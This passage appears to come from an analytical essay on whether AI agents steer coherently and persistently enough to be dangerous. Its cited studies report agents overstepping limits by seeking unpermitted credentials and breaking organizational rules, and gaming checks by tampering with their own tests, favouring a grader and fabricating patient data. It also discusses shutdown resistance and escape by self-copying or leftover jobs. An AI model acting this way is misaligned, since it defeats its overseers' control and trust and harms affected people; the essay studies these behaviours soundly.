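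There was little evidence of this behavior when most of these arguments appeared. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. Researchers have since run shutdown tests on language-model agents, which can show how some agents behave when the first three conditions hold.

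### Widening the range of disturbances

A system can steer robustly against a narrow range of disturbances without resisting shutdown. A thermostat copes with almost any weather and a chess program copes with every legal move, but neither range includes someone switching the system off. If we count shutdown attempts among the disturbances, a system that steers robustly against all of them will resist shutdown, but only by definition. As with Soares's argument, we still need a reason to expect that a system skilled at handling ordinary obstacles will also be skilled at handling human interference.

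Steering can lead to resisting shutdown partly because actions that guard against accidental failures often also work against deliberate shutdowns. For example, many servers run a small supervisor program that restarts another program whenever it stops. This is useful after a crash, but if an administrator kills the program directly, the supervisor may start it again, because it detects only that the program has stopped. A few lines of code can therefore resist a shutdown without anything like a desire. Engineers prevent this by adding an explicit exception, a separate command that makes the supervisor stop the program and leave it off.

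Agents on long tasks need more general versions of the same skill. They have to restart failed jobs, recover lost access, find another route when the first is blocked, and get more computing power when they run out. Each of these abilities also works against obstacles that people put there on purpose. Agents that practice handling interruptions learn to model their own shutdown, and their recovery tools make it possible to resist it. Stopping an agent during a longer task also leaves more of its target unfinished. Widening the range this way therefore makes the first three conditions more likely to hold, but it doesn't make the agent favor compliance.

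Developers can also add interruptions where the agent should stop. The agent then has to distinguish a person's decision from an accident, which is easy when it gets a message that someone has ended the run, but much harder when it can see only that it has lost access.

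## How consistent must the steering be?

If the heating and the air conditioning in a house run at the same time, they use a lot of power and the temperature hardly changes. An AI agent could waste its abilities in the same way, by making an outcome more likely with some actions and less likely with others. A system is coherent to the extent that its choices work toward one consistent set of targets. Arguments from steering don't refer to what a system wants, but they still assume that it is somewhat coherent, because a system that keeps undoing its own work won't bring about much.

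Suppose each action moves the world one unit toward an outcome or one unit away from it. If a system takes N actions and a share p of them point toward the outcome, the net movement is N × (2p − 1). With 100 actions, a system that is 90 percent consistent moves the world 80 units, one that is 60 percent consistent moves it 20, and one that is 50 percent consistent produces no net movement. A system capable of more actions can have a larger effect with less consistency, since 10,000 actions at 55 percent add up to 1,000 units. The formula only works when actions can cancel, and some actions can't be reversed. For example, an agent that deletes a database with no backup can't restore it later.

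### The money pump

Some writers have argued that advanced AI will be coherent because an incoherent agent wastes resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It starts with A and ten dollars. It pays a trader one dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent has A again, but only seven dollars. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

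This is a money pump. It leads the agent into a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The argument for coherence runs:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

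Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an action has a 30 percent chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 70 percent chance of one with utility 2, its expected utility is 4.4.

People often support step 1 with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries over outcomes. We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

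- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix both with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and keep Y when Z is likely enough.

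The agent in the money pump violates transitivity. But the theorem is only about which preferences we can represent in this way, and it doesn't involve trades or losses. We need a separate argument to show that violating each condition makes an agent worse off.

### Any history maximizes something

According to one version of the argument, people shouldn't expect to notice incoherence in a superintelligent agent, because the agent could notice it too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, his main point is that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

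For example, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent pays three dollars to get A back, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximizes its utility by letting the trader exploit it. We can do the same for a robot that only twitches. So we can't infer anything about what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

An agent that keeps trading A for C, C for B, and B for A can be described as maximizing utility only if its utility function can cover whole histories. If the function covers only which item the agent ends up with, C must have a higher utility than A, B a higher utility than C, and A a higher utility than B, which is impossible. The argument for coherence therefore needs the assumption that an AI's preferences are about outcomes. Its defenders reply that training makes this true, because reinforcement learning that scores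 results will give low scores to strategies that repeat such cycles. That is a good reason to expect some coherence, but it depends on what developers choose to score, and the coherence theorem adds little to it.

Flint's definition of an optimizing system mostly avoids Shah's objection, because the system has to reach a small set of arrangements of the world from many starting points. A twitching robot doesn't do that, unless we count its own twitches as the arrangement.

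### Gaps in an agent's preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, went through the theorems that people cite for step 1 and found that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments show how an agent can lose money for certain, but they constrain only its beliefs about probabilities. The complete class theorem covers dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity.

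Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point, because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it, but an agent with a "preferential gap" would still have no preference.

An agent with a gap can avoid a money pump by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, an agent that starts with the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, because it has no preference in either trade. It would then have lost a dollar. With the policy, it refuses the second swap and keeps the album, because it has already turned down the egg with a dollar. This doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it never preferred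 the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the policy works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

The better reply, for anyone worried about danger, is that an AI can steer outcomes even if there are gaps in its preferences. It might have no preference between two projects and still persistently pursue whichever one it starts. A weaker reply is that "coherence theorem" can refer more loosely to any result that connects avoiding some kind of self-defeat with some kind of consistency. Several theorems fit that description, but together they don't establish step 1.

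### Is full coherence worth the cost?

Step 2 is also doubtful, because some successful organizations have preferences that a trader could exploit. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Such a cycle rarely ruins a company, because an outsider would need to know the board's preferences and offer the right trades. False information and threats are usually easier ways to exploit someone, and consistent preferences don't protect against them.

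Checking every preference for consistency with every other one also takes computing power that an AI could use for its tasks. And the cyclic agent can't easily decide which of its three preferences to drop, because dropping any one would stop the pump and its preferences give it no clear reason to choose one over another.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that an agent with conflicting urges toward different outcomes has a reason to become more consistent, so a weakly goal-directed agent may become more goal-directed. This pressure seems real, but it should be strongest in situations that an AI often meets and in which inconsistency leads to much worse results. An AI might therefore become very consistent about finishing software tasks while staying inconsistent about things that were never tested in training.

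### How consistent are the errors of real models?

Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) "hot mess theory" predicts nearly the opposite, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be. In an accompanying small survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

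Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task and divided the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which tests the model's code passed in each attempt. Here is how the formula would work for a task with two tests:

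| Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. These models date from 2025 and are now far behind the best systems.

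Across all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in the attempts with longer reasoning, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. For most models, a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence, but this effect was much smaller.

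The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

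When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single answer to such a question can be poor evidence of a stable target.

### What the measure leaves out

In a forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence measures the share of error that is random, not the amount. In the table above, the model that passes 90 percent of the tests has the highest error-incoherence. A superhuman system that almost never failed could score close to 1, which would be no reason to feel safe. RobertM also points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions.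 A small model that fails in the same way every time may lack the ability to do better rather than be pursuing the wrong target.

The o3 experiment shows how misleading the share can be. The later checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9 percent of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. If we count broken promises as errors and treat all the runs as attempts at one task, error-incoherence is 0.13 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, even though the checkpoint seems to have been steering toward the grader's approval in both.

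Variation can also be part of good play. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in some games is random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors, for example, chooses each move a third of the time.

A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the result about length. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. This property of the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered them.

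One of the study's authors replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study doesn't measure whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. This is a serious gap for judging danger, because an agent could competently steer toward a different harmful outcome each time it runs, and its failures would look random across runs.

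Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all systems whose state changes over time. RobertM replies in a post that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet language models do it very well. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build agents that stay on track during long tasks.

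The study still provides some evidence. A commenter who defended it argued that if models' abilities carried over to new situations better than their intended targets did, their failures should usually be consistent, like those of the agent that kept running past the coin to the end of the level. Mostly random failures would count against that, but only weakly here, because the tasks had clear right answers and gave the models little opportunity to show a hidden target.

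### If most failures were random

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

This would change which safeguards work. Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If it gets the same 10 percent of questions wrong in every attempt, the majority will still be wrong 10 percent of the time. In the study, averaging several of o4-mini's attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged. But combining attempts works only if people can compare them before acting on any, so it doesn't help after an agent has sent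 a payment or deleted a file.

Random failures would make a sustained effort to escape control less likely, but systematic failures could still become more important over time. Part of a model's bias, or systematic error, can come from developers rewarding the wrong thing. The researchers think this problem was negligible in their own tasks. Where it does exist, they worry that it would become the main source of error, because greater capability would reduce the other kinds of error but not this one.

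### Three levels of coherence

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for three different properties:

- Global coherence means that all of a system's choices, in every task and setting, fit a single ranking of outcomes.
- Coherence within a task means that its choices during that task push toward the same outcome.
- Coherence about control means that it consistently favors one side in the few choices that affect whether people can monitor, correct or stop it.

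The expected-utility argument is about global coherence, but a system can be powerful without much of it. Google is far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is probably less coherent, as a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out.

An agent's consistent preference for keeping control is easy to miss. Suppose an agent chooses between two options 1,000 times, and one option always leaves it with more access. In 990 of these choices the access doesn't matter, and the agent picks at random. In the other ten, people are trying to limit what it can do, and it always picks the option with more access. On average it will pick that option 505 times in total, which looks just like chance. To find the pattern, an observer has to examine those ten choices separately.

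The definitions by Flint, Soares and Karnofsky don't need global coherence. They do need coherence within a task. Coherence about control comes in when they, or others, use the definitions to argue that a system would be dangerous:

| Formulation | Global coherence | Coherence within a task | Coherence about control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flint: an optimizing system | Not needed | Needed until the system reaches its target set | Needed only if the disturbances include human interference |
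| Soares: "wanting" an outcome | Not needed | Needed to get past the obstacles | Needed for the claim that the AI would work around people who try to correct it |
| Karnofsky: "aiming" at an outcome | Not needed | Needed in how the system selects its plans | Needed for the claim that the AI would try to defeat humanity |

How long the target has to last is a separate question.

### How much inconsistency is compatible with danger?

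Harm that takes only one action requires almost no consistency. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of doing something disastrous on each of 100 independent occasions, the chance that it does so at least once is 63 percent. But this is a risk of accidents and doesn't depend on steering.

A plan with many steps requires much more consistency. If it has 20 steps and an agent takes the right action at each one 90 percent of the time, it will complete the plan without a mistake 12 percent of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance of success rises to 82 percent. An inconsistent agent can still be dangerous, then, if it notices its mistakes and has time to correct them. But it has an 88 percent chance of making at least one mistake along the way, and each mistake gives people a chance to notice what it is doing.

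The agent must be most consistent when people are trying to stop it and can keep trying. If it has a 90 percent chance of resisting each attempt, it has a 35 percent chance of still running after ten attempts. If it has a 50 percent chance of resisting each one, the chance that it is still running falls to about 0.1 percent. Repeated attempts no longer protect people if the agent can put itself beyond their reach, such as by copying itself to computers they don't control, because it has to succeed at that only once.

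## How long must a target last, and across what boundaries?

A target's persistence is how long a system keeps steering toward it, and its horizon is how far ahead the targeted outcome lies. A thermostat may steer toward the same temperature for twenty years while responding only to the current reading, so its target has great persistence and almost no horizon. Someone may spend only an afternoon writing a will that decides who gets a house decades later, which takes a long horizon but little persistence. Either property can matter to whether a system is dangerous, and how much of each it needs depends on the harm.

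### Five ways for a target to last

An AI agent's target could stay the same in five respects. In each case, something has to store the target, and how it is stored affects how people could change it. A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| The target stays the same | What could store it | Harm this would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a task | The prompt and the record of the work so far | Whatever one run can do, such as a long intrusion into a network |
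| From one task to the next | The weights, or notes that the agent keeps | Plans too long for a single run |
| When the prompt changes | The weights, or a long record that outweighs the new prompt | Working against the person who gives the instructions |
| Across copies of a model | The weights, or memory that the copies share | Copies that help one another, or carry on after people stop one of them |
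| Through retraining | Weights that the new training leaves alone | Failure of the developers' main way to correct a model |

Soares's argument about long tasks supports only the claim that a target persists within a task. Christiano's objection, that a new prompt could give the same system a different target, is about the third row.

### Slipping and recovering

Suppose an agent has a 99 percent chance of staying on target at each step, and never returns to the target once it has left it. It then has about a 37 percent chance of still being on target after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰).

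Now suppose that an agent that has slipped has a 20 percent chance of returning at each step. If s is the chance of slipping and r the chance of returning, the long-run share of steps on target is:

r ÷ (r + s) = 0.2 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 95 percent

The agent still slips about once every hundred steps, but each lapse lasts only five steps on average. For long runs, recovering from slips matters more than making them rare:

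| Chance of slipping per step | Chance of returning per step | On target after 100 steps | On target after 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 37% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 0% | 90% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 95% |

An agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can recover. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models shopping-related tasks that required finding the right tools among 1,665. In some versions, they sabotaged tools the agent would need but always left at least one way to complete the task. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, solved 52 percent of the tasks without sabotage and 11 percent under the harshest version. Agents had particular trouble when a broken tool gave a wrong answer instead of an error message. These agents lost their route to the target rather than the target itself, but an agent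 that can't recover will fail in either case.

### Goal drift within a task

An agent shows goal drift when it gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) was the first thorough attempt to measure this. The agents in the study managed a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in it. They then received news articles and emails that pressured them toward a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly ordered them to switch. The drift score measures how much less closely an agent follows its original goal than it does in a run without this pressure. If an agent puts 80 percent of its budget into stocks that fit its original goal without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2.

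All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. With profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Other models also stopped buying the wrong stocks more reliably than they sold the ones they already held.

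The agents seemed to drift because they copied the pattern of their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. Forgetting instructions that were far back in the text does not seem to explain most of the drift, since most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length.

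Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, using a score that returns to zero if an agent recovers. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run, after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others stated the right goal but failed to act on it. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well, so the effect depends a lot on the setting.

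Agents in late 2026 stay on target through far longer runs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from an empty folder, which took about a thousand model calls on average. The software compressed an agent's record of its work several times during a run, so the agent could have lost track of its goal. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of a run, and a language model judged that between 96 and 100 percent of them still served the task. On the largest games, the figure for the model Kimi K3 was lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5 percent, and rose to 96.2 percent in the last.

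Nobody was trying to push these agents off course, and staying on target didn't make them succeed. The best setup scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games did what the instructions asked. Still, we can no longer count on language models to drift off target during long tasks. Less drift can make an agent safer or more dangerous because, as Menon and colleagues point out, an agent that drifts also has trouble carrying out a long deception.

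Drift can be hard to tell from sensible adaptation. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end of the largest games, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still lack a general criterion for drift or for staying on target.

### When the task or the prompt changes

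Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when someone replaces the goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited its original instructions to tell it to minimize emissions, without sending a message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

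The models that carried on kept pursuing the old target after the prompt that set it had changed. They may not have detected the edit, or may have given more weight to their earlier actions. Neither explanation involves defending a goal, but it could still be a bad mistake to edit a running agent's instructions and assume it will follow the new ones. Starting a new run without the old record would remove this source of persistence.

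A target that comes from training would persist in a new run. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, looked for such targets by giving coding agents a standing rule and 12 requests in a row. One rule was to save time by relying on an earlier identity check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. Comments in the code argued that this was unsafe. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. A language model checking only for deliberate violations found that their share had risen from 0 to 100 percent.

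When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, the agents drifted little, so they weren't just following whatever they had read last. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 seem to have learned a preference for security and privacy in training, and the comments gave it more influence. Grok Code Fast 1, from xAI, sometimes gave up users' privacy when comments said this would make the data more useful. An agent might also reasonably conclude from a comment about a legal investigation that its user would want the rule broken. Still, this is some evidence of targets that last from one request to the next and can override a prompt. The o3 checkpoint that favored its grader across many coding tasks is another example.

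A target can also be strong while it lasts and then disappear. One commenter compared this to an apple pie business that closes without resistance when pies stop being profitable. The commenter gave wanting to get outdoors every day as a personal example, and contrasted it with eating and staying warm, goals that had hardly changed since birth.

The comparison assumes an idealized economy, and real businesses sometimes lobby for subsidies to stay open. But it shows that getting past obstacles to a goal and protecting the goal are separate abilities. An agent that drops its targets this way would work hard on a task but would not resist when the user cancelled it. The models that immediately switched from the profit goal to the emissions goal behaved like this.

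### Copies and retraining

Copies of a model can have different targets even though they have the same weights. Two copies of Stockfish that play each other steer toward opposite results. Similarly, each copy of a model that seeks reward may seek only the reward for its own run. Redwood Research argues that one such copy would report another's misbehavior if that earned it a reward. Copies that steer toward the same state of the world, such as a company's control of a market, would have much more reason to help one another.

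A shared target could also arise after release. In Redwood Research's account, one copy picks up an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or from an ambitious task someone gave it, and the goal spreads through memory or other text that copies share. If one run in a million picked up such a goal, the chance that at least one of three million runs did so would be 95 percent. Most such goals would presumably not spread. As a precedent, Redwood Research cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X, and attributes this to a chance trait that spread. The experiments in which models inherited drift from GPT-4o mini also show that a record can carry a target from one model to another, though only when researchers handed the record over. Evidence that agents in real use pass on aims through messages would be more worrying.

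Persistence through retraining is the hardest kind to study, since a test that only changes prompts can't reveal it. Arike and colleagues say their results cover only goals given in prompts. They point to 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. In Brown and Young's mazes, traces of the first goal survived training on a second one. Developers want some kinds of persistence, as when OpenAI's training on beneficial traits made a model harder to corrupt with later training on unsafe medical answers. Some tendencies therefore survive some retraining, but these results are far from showing that an agent's target would survive a determined effort to remove it.

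### The model and the system around it

Suppose a company's server starts a fresh AI agent every morning. The agent reads a file that says "make our website the most visited in the country", reads the previous agent's notes, works for an hour, adds its own notes and stops. No agent remembers anything or works toward anything after its hour is up, but after a year of this, the server, the files and the model together have pursued one target for the whole year.

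Commenters replying to Soares raised this problem. One suggested drawing a box around a model that has no goals of its own and examining what goes in and out. You would see no worrying wantlike behavior, but you might see plenty if you drew a larger box that included the software that keeps calling the model. Another commenter made the same point with a calculator, which is plainly a tool even when it is part of a machine that pursues some outcome in the world.

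The surrounding software can supply the persistence that a model lacks. If the software restarts the agent that slips 1 percent of the time and never recovers by itself, giving it the original prompt every ten steps, that agent will be on target about 95 percent of the time, as often as the agent that recovers without help. Someone who tested only the model would conclude that it can't stay on target for long. Veedrac's program that repeatedly calls a language model also works this way.

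Whether this is worrying depends on who controls the files. A participant in the discussion argued that people had designed and understood the loops around the agents of 2023, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in plain text. The participant concluded that such an agent could achieve long-term outcomes without the model, the poorly understood part, adding a hidden target. Kokotajlo agreed that people would be in a fairly good position if such a system's thoughts stayed visible and honest.

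Both thought that a lot of reinforcement learning could undermine this arrangement, because the agent's skill would come less from software that people wrote and more from training that they don't understand. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning. The website company can still change the target by editing one file, but only if it knows which file matters and the agent can't rewrite it. Stopping that morning's agent would change little, because the server would start another the next day.

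### Does the horizon matter more?

One commenter thought that how dangerous an AI is depends a lot on how far into the future its wants extend. An agent that steers only toward today's result gains nothing by sabotaging next year's safety tests. It also gains nothing by behaving well for months while it waits for a better opportunity, so Redwood Research expects people to notice such agents' misbehavior early, though they may not find it alarming enough to stop.

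A long horizon makes patience useful, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its target. An agent could spend an hour planning for the next ten years and then accept a different task. The plan does no harm if nobody carries it out, but once the agent has started carrying it out, it may no longer matter whether the agent still has the target.

### Can one run do enough harm?

Suppose a company connects an agent to the controls of a regional power grid and tells it to cut consumption by 30 percent before midnight. The agent could do this by blacking out several cities. The target would expire at midnight, but the deaths of people whose medical equipment failed would be permanent. To cause them, the agent would only have to pursue the target for a few hours, with access that nobody should have given it. It wouldn't need to remember earlier tasks, get help from copies of itself or resist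 new prompts.

A larger catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of their own future, would probably take many more steps. Redwood Research notes that an agent that cares only about its current run can't easily take over if that run has only a few actions. But runs can now be long. The longest in Bai and colleagues' study had 14,407 model calls. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing that run without a slip, an agent could slip at most about once in 137,000 calls on average. An agent that slips once in a hundred calls but recovers as in the earlier example would still spend about 13,700 of the 14,407 calls on target.

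An agent could do a great deal of harm in that time, but a lapse can also expose what it is doing, and people would respond while it was still running. If they could keep responding for weeks or months, the agent would need to run for that long, cause something irreversible before they responded, or leave behind something that continued its work, such as a program, a scheduled job or another agent with the same instructions. A time limit on the original run therefore protects people only if it also ends whatever the agent has started.

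## What do agents do in controlled tests when they are blocked?

A time limit or an off switch protects people only if an agent doesn't get around it. Soares's argument about long tasks doesn't settle whether an agent that is good at getting past ordinary obstacles, such as missing files and failed tests, would also get past obstacles that people put there on purpose. Researchers have studied this by giving agents tasks that they can't finish by permitted means and recording what the agents do. These tests have used locked folders, company rules, performance targets that honest work can't meet, and shutdown.

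### Barriers that only a person can remove

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 102 software repair tasks that an agent could complete in a working environment. They then broke the environment in one of twelve ways to create a test called ImpasseBench. Six of the faults were barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a read-only folder containing the faulty code. Some of the others cleared after a retry, so an agent that gave up at the first error would also do badly. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

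For each barrier, the researchers specified what an agent had to see before it could know it was stuck. With the read-only folder, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either check who owned the folder or try and fail to change the permissions. Agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6 percent of the runs with a barrier, after an average of seven or eight steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and in 33.5 percent of runs they used up the whole budget. They could have stopped honestly at any time by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

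Repeating a command that has already failed is wasteful but mostly harmless, and it shows little skill at steering outcomes. But some agents tried to get around the block. They tried to obtain credentials they had no permission to use, or tampered with the tests of their own work. The researchers counted these unsafe requests even when the system refused them, and every one came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

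The researchers also ran each task with a tool for asking a human for help and instructions to use it for problems the agent couldn't fix. The share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89 percent to 0.68 percent. If these rates were typical and runs were independent, a company whose agents hit 100 such barriers would have a 98 percent chance of at least one unsafe request without the tool, and about a 50 percent chance with it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

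Agents that persisted longer didn't always make more unsafe requests, although Chen and colleagues blame those requests on agents persisting for too long. GPT-5.6 Sol never used up its budget at a barrier, yet it made unsafe requests in 4.1 percent of those runs. Kimi K2.5 used up its budget in more than 70 percent of them and made unsafe requests in 3.3 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of unsafe requests, at 18 percent. So an agent may make an unsafe request even if it gives up fairly early.

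Offering a way out also had a small drawback, because in ten runs agents asked for help with a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had kept trying. Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B, for example, asked for help in only about a fifth of the runs with a barrier. In a separate test, the researchers had the surrounding software point out the evidence to this model and suggest that it review its options, which raised its rate of asking for help from 16.3 to 42.5 percent.

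### Rules that stand in the way

A read-only folder might be an accident, so an agent that tries to get past it isn't necessarily overriding anyone's decision. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents explicit rules instead. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven invented organizations, and an agent can fully complete each task only by breaking a rule. In one, a research grant payment needs two signatures and has only one. Nobody who could approve the payment is available, so the agent should stop and report that it couldn't finish.

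The rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's own instructions. In some runs, the software also pressed the agent to finish. It told the agent to see the task through, and sent up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. The study covered 12 open models and 13,968 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which agents broke the rule:

| Model | Rule in a document, no pressure | Rule in a document, pressure | Rule from the user, no pressure | Rule from the user, pressure |
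| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 12 | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke documented rules most often and GLM 5.3 least often. Pressure made violations more common, but where the rule appeared mattered much more. This fits Christiano's view that people can set an agent's target through its prompt. The user's words seem to shape the target, and the agent seems to give less weight to rules it finds along the way. This is a problem for organizations that keep most of their rules in documents.

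The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3 percent of the violations of documented rules under pressure, the rule's text had appeared before the agent first used one of the organization's work tools. A language model examined 98 of these runs and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. In the grant scenario, Gemma 4 12B noted that a special payment option was only for payments that a bank had returned, and then used it anyway. When the user stated the rule, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

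Some violations were not deliberate workarounds. Among the 178 violations that the language model examined, agents used an exception route after the normal one failed in 52 cases, but in 37 they broke the rule while running a test or by mistake. Incompetence doesn't fully explain the low violation rates. GLM 5.3 took the same kind of action in 94 percent of control tasks where no rule forbade it, so it could evidently do the work and still stop at a rule. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that an AI could want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity.

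Agents sometimes falsify data when the facts keep them from meeting a target. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety limits. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Minimax-M2.7 treated the test results of 25 ineligible patients as probable errors and replaced them with invented ones.

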